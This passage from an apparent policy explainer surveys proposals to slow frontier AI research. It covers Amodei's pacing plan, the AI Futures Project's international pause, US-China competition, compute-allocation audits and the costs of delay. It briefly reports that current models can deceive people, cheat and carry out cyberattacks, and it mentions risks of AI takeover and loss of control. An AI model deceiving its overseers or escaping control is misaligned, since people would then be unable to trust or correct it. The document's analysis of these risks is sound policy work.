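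The third priority is to help society adapt if an explosion happens anyway. Governments would need emergency plans for mass job losses or a loss of control over AI, as well as better medical defences against AI-designed viruses. Chan and colleagues also want legal limits on how governments use AI, and AI tools that citizens can use to detect and challenge abuses. New laws and institutions can take years to set up, so they would come too late if work began only after an explosion had started.

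The AI Futures Project wants a much longer slowdown. Its proposal *AI 2040: Plan A* is, in the words of Lawfare, "a policy pathway to delaying superintelligence". It depends on an international agreement. Lifland describes how the United States might get there:

1. It pauses AI R&D as soon as possible, to gain time and show China that it is serious.
2. It tries very hard to negotiate an international slowdown, such as Plan A.
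3. If the talks fail and China seems determined to race, it resumes development as slowly as it can without falling behind, and tries to slow China down. The AI Futures Project calls this fallback Plan B.

The goal at every step is to prevent anyone from building AI that could threaten humanity's survival until researchers know with high confidence how to build it safely. For the first step, the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests a temporary ban on improving frontier models, including those that companies use only internally. The government could enforce the ban by requiring companies to use all their compute to run finished models.

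Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable. He thinks companies can make the risks very small if they make the right choices, and Lifland reads him as believing that a slowdown within the United States would probably be enough. A fairly short American slowdown might suffice if Amodei is right about how much time alignment needs. Lifland expects alignment to take many more years, even with AI's help, in which case the American lead over China is far too short and only an international deal would provide enough time.

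Paul Christiano argued in 2018 that takeoff would probably be slow. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, reports that Christiano thinks AI systems could take over within 6 to 12 months, and that he too now wants development to pause until alignment and security are much better.

### Self-interest, rivals and China

In his September essay, Amodei acknowledged that when Anthropic argues for regulating AI, people accuse it of regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes regulation for its own benefit. The suspicion is reasonable because large companies can afford audits and safety teams more easily than small ones, and a limit on the pace of progress could protect the leaders from competitors.

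Parts of Amodei's November plan don't fit the charge well. The waiting period would apply to the companies with the most capable models, including his own. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes him in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* as saying that states should mostly be free to pass stricter laws and that obeying the new rules should not protect companies from lawsuits. A company that wanted shelter from regulation would probably ask for the opposite. But someone could still abuse a well-meant law. Chan and colleagues warn that a badly designed one might let a government slow down every company except its favourite.

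A more common objection is that a company or country that slows down will lose to one that doesn't. Amodei writes that the leading American companies' models are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. He shares the worry about China and wants to keep restricting chip exports while seeking cooperation on safety.

Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, replies that the main American advantage is having about nine times as much AI compute as China, rather than a few months' lead in research. As AI takes over more of the research, having more compute increasingly means having more researchers and experiments, so the United States could slow down and still catch up later. Parrack considers ways this could fail, such as China pooling its chips when American companies can't, or export controls breaking down.

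A strict American slowdown would be much safer if American companies could share their research or if China slowed down too. Suppose the United States and China both now spend 64% of their AI compute on capabilities research, and the United States cuts its share to 15%. By a rough estimate, American companies together would still have about twice as much compute for that research as China. But if four equal companies divided it, each would have only about half as much as a single Chinese project that pooled the country's compute.

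Ord points out that recursive self-improvement would widen the gap between a leader and a rival a few months behind, making it more likely that the winner takes everything. This gives rivals a stronger reason to race, but those who fear losing also have a reason to prefer an agreement. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank that responded to the July letter, recommends that the United States use its existing talks with China on AI to write joint guidelines and prepare ways to verify compliance.

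### Checking that companies have slowed down

Lifland (2026) argues in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that for nearly every restriction on AI research short of switching off the chips, auditors need to know how a company uses its compute to check compliance. Even a waiting period requires this, since a company could secretly use a new model for research on unmonitored chips.

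Dean and Larsen (2026) describe such an audit in the full version of *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*. A company would log every job on its chips, including who ran it, which model and data it used, and how long it took. It would then sort the jobs into categories, such as serving customers or capabilities research, and an independent auditor would check the result.

They concede that the basic version would not withstand a company determined to cheat, but think further measures could limit the error to about 6%. If that meant 6% of a company's total compute, a company that reported using 15% for capabilities research could be using 21%. That would weaken the cap, but 21% is still well below the 64% in their example.

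Separating safety research from capabilities research may be harder than counting chips. A method that helps people supervise AI could make models both safer and more capable, and a company could label much of its capabilities research as safety work. METR's planned check at Anthropic, which Anthropic dropped, would have tested how well an outsider can make this distinction.

The government's proposed power to block dangerous models faces a different problem, because it depends on judging how dangerous a model is. METR could not confidently rule out misalignment even in models it thought posed little risk. The AI Futures Project supports the power but would rather rely on compute caps, which don't require that judgment.

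### What delay would cost and how people would use the time

Slower research would also delay AI's benefits. Amodei believes that AI could cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years, and writes that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. A two-month delay in research would do real harm if it postponed such cures by as long, and the delay of many years that the AI Futures Project wants would do far more.

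How much people would lose from a slowdown depends partly on how research is slowed. Cutting compute for capabilities research would leave more chips for customers, so doctors and scientists could make greater use of existing models while they waited for better ones. Advocates of a long slowdown can also argue that a catastrophe caused by AI could destroy its benefits altogether, and this argument is strongest if the added time would greatly reduce the risk.

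Amodei thinks slowing AI research would now help safety work catch up. He argues that slowing down made little sense in 2023, because studying alignment in the models of that time was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models can deceive people, cheat and carry out cyberattacks, so researchers can study these problems directly.

Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, is more doubtful because he thinks stopping AI progress could be a blunder if companies later resumed in a worse position. Adjusting the speed of development seems better to him, but he complains that nobody has settled what pacing means in practice. Without a definition, supporters can promise benefits that no policy would deliver.

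OpenAI's Superalignment team did not get all the chips the company had promised it, which is another reason to doubt that companies would make good use of a delay. A rule could require a company to meet a safety standard before it continues, as Pachocki's proposal does, but someone then has to judge whether the company has met it. A fixed wait avoids that judgement, but it ends on schedule even if tests have found a problem that nobody knows how to fix.
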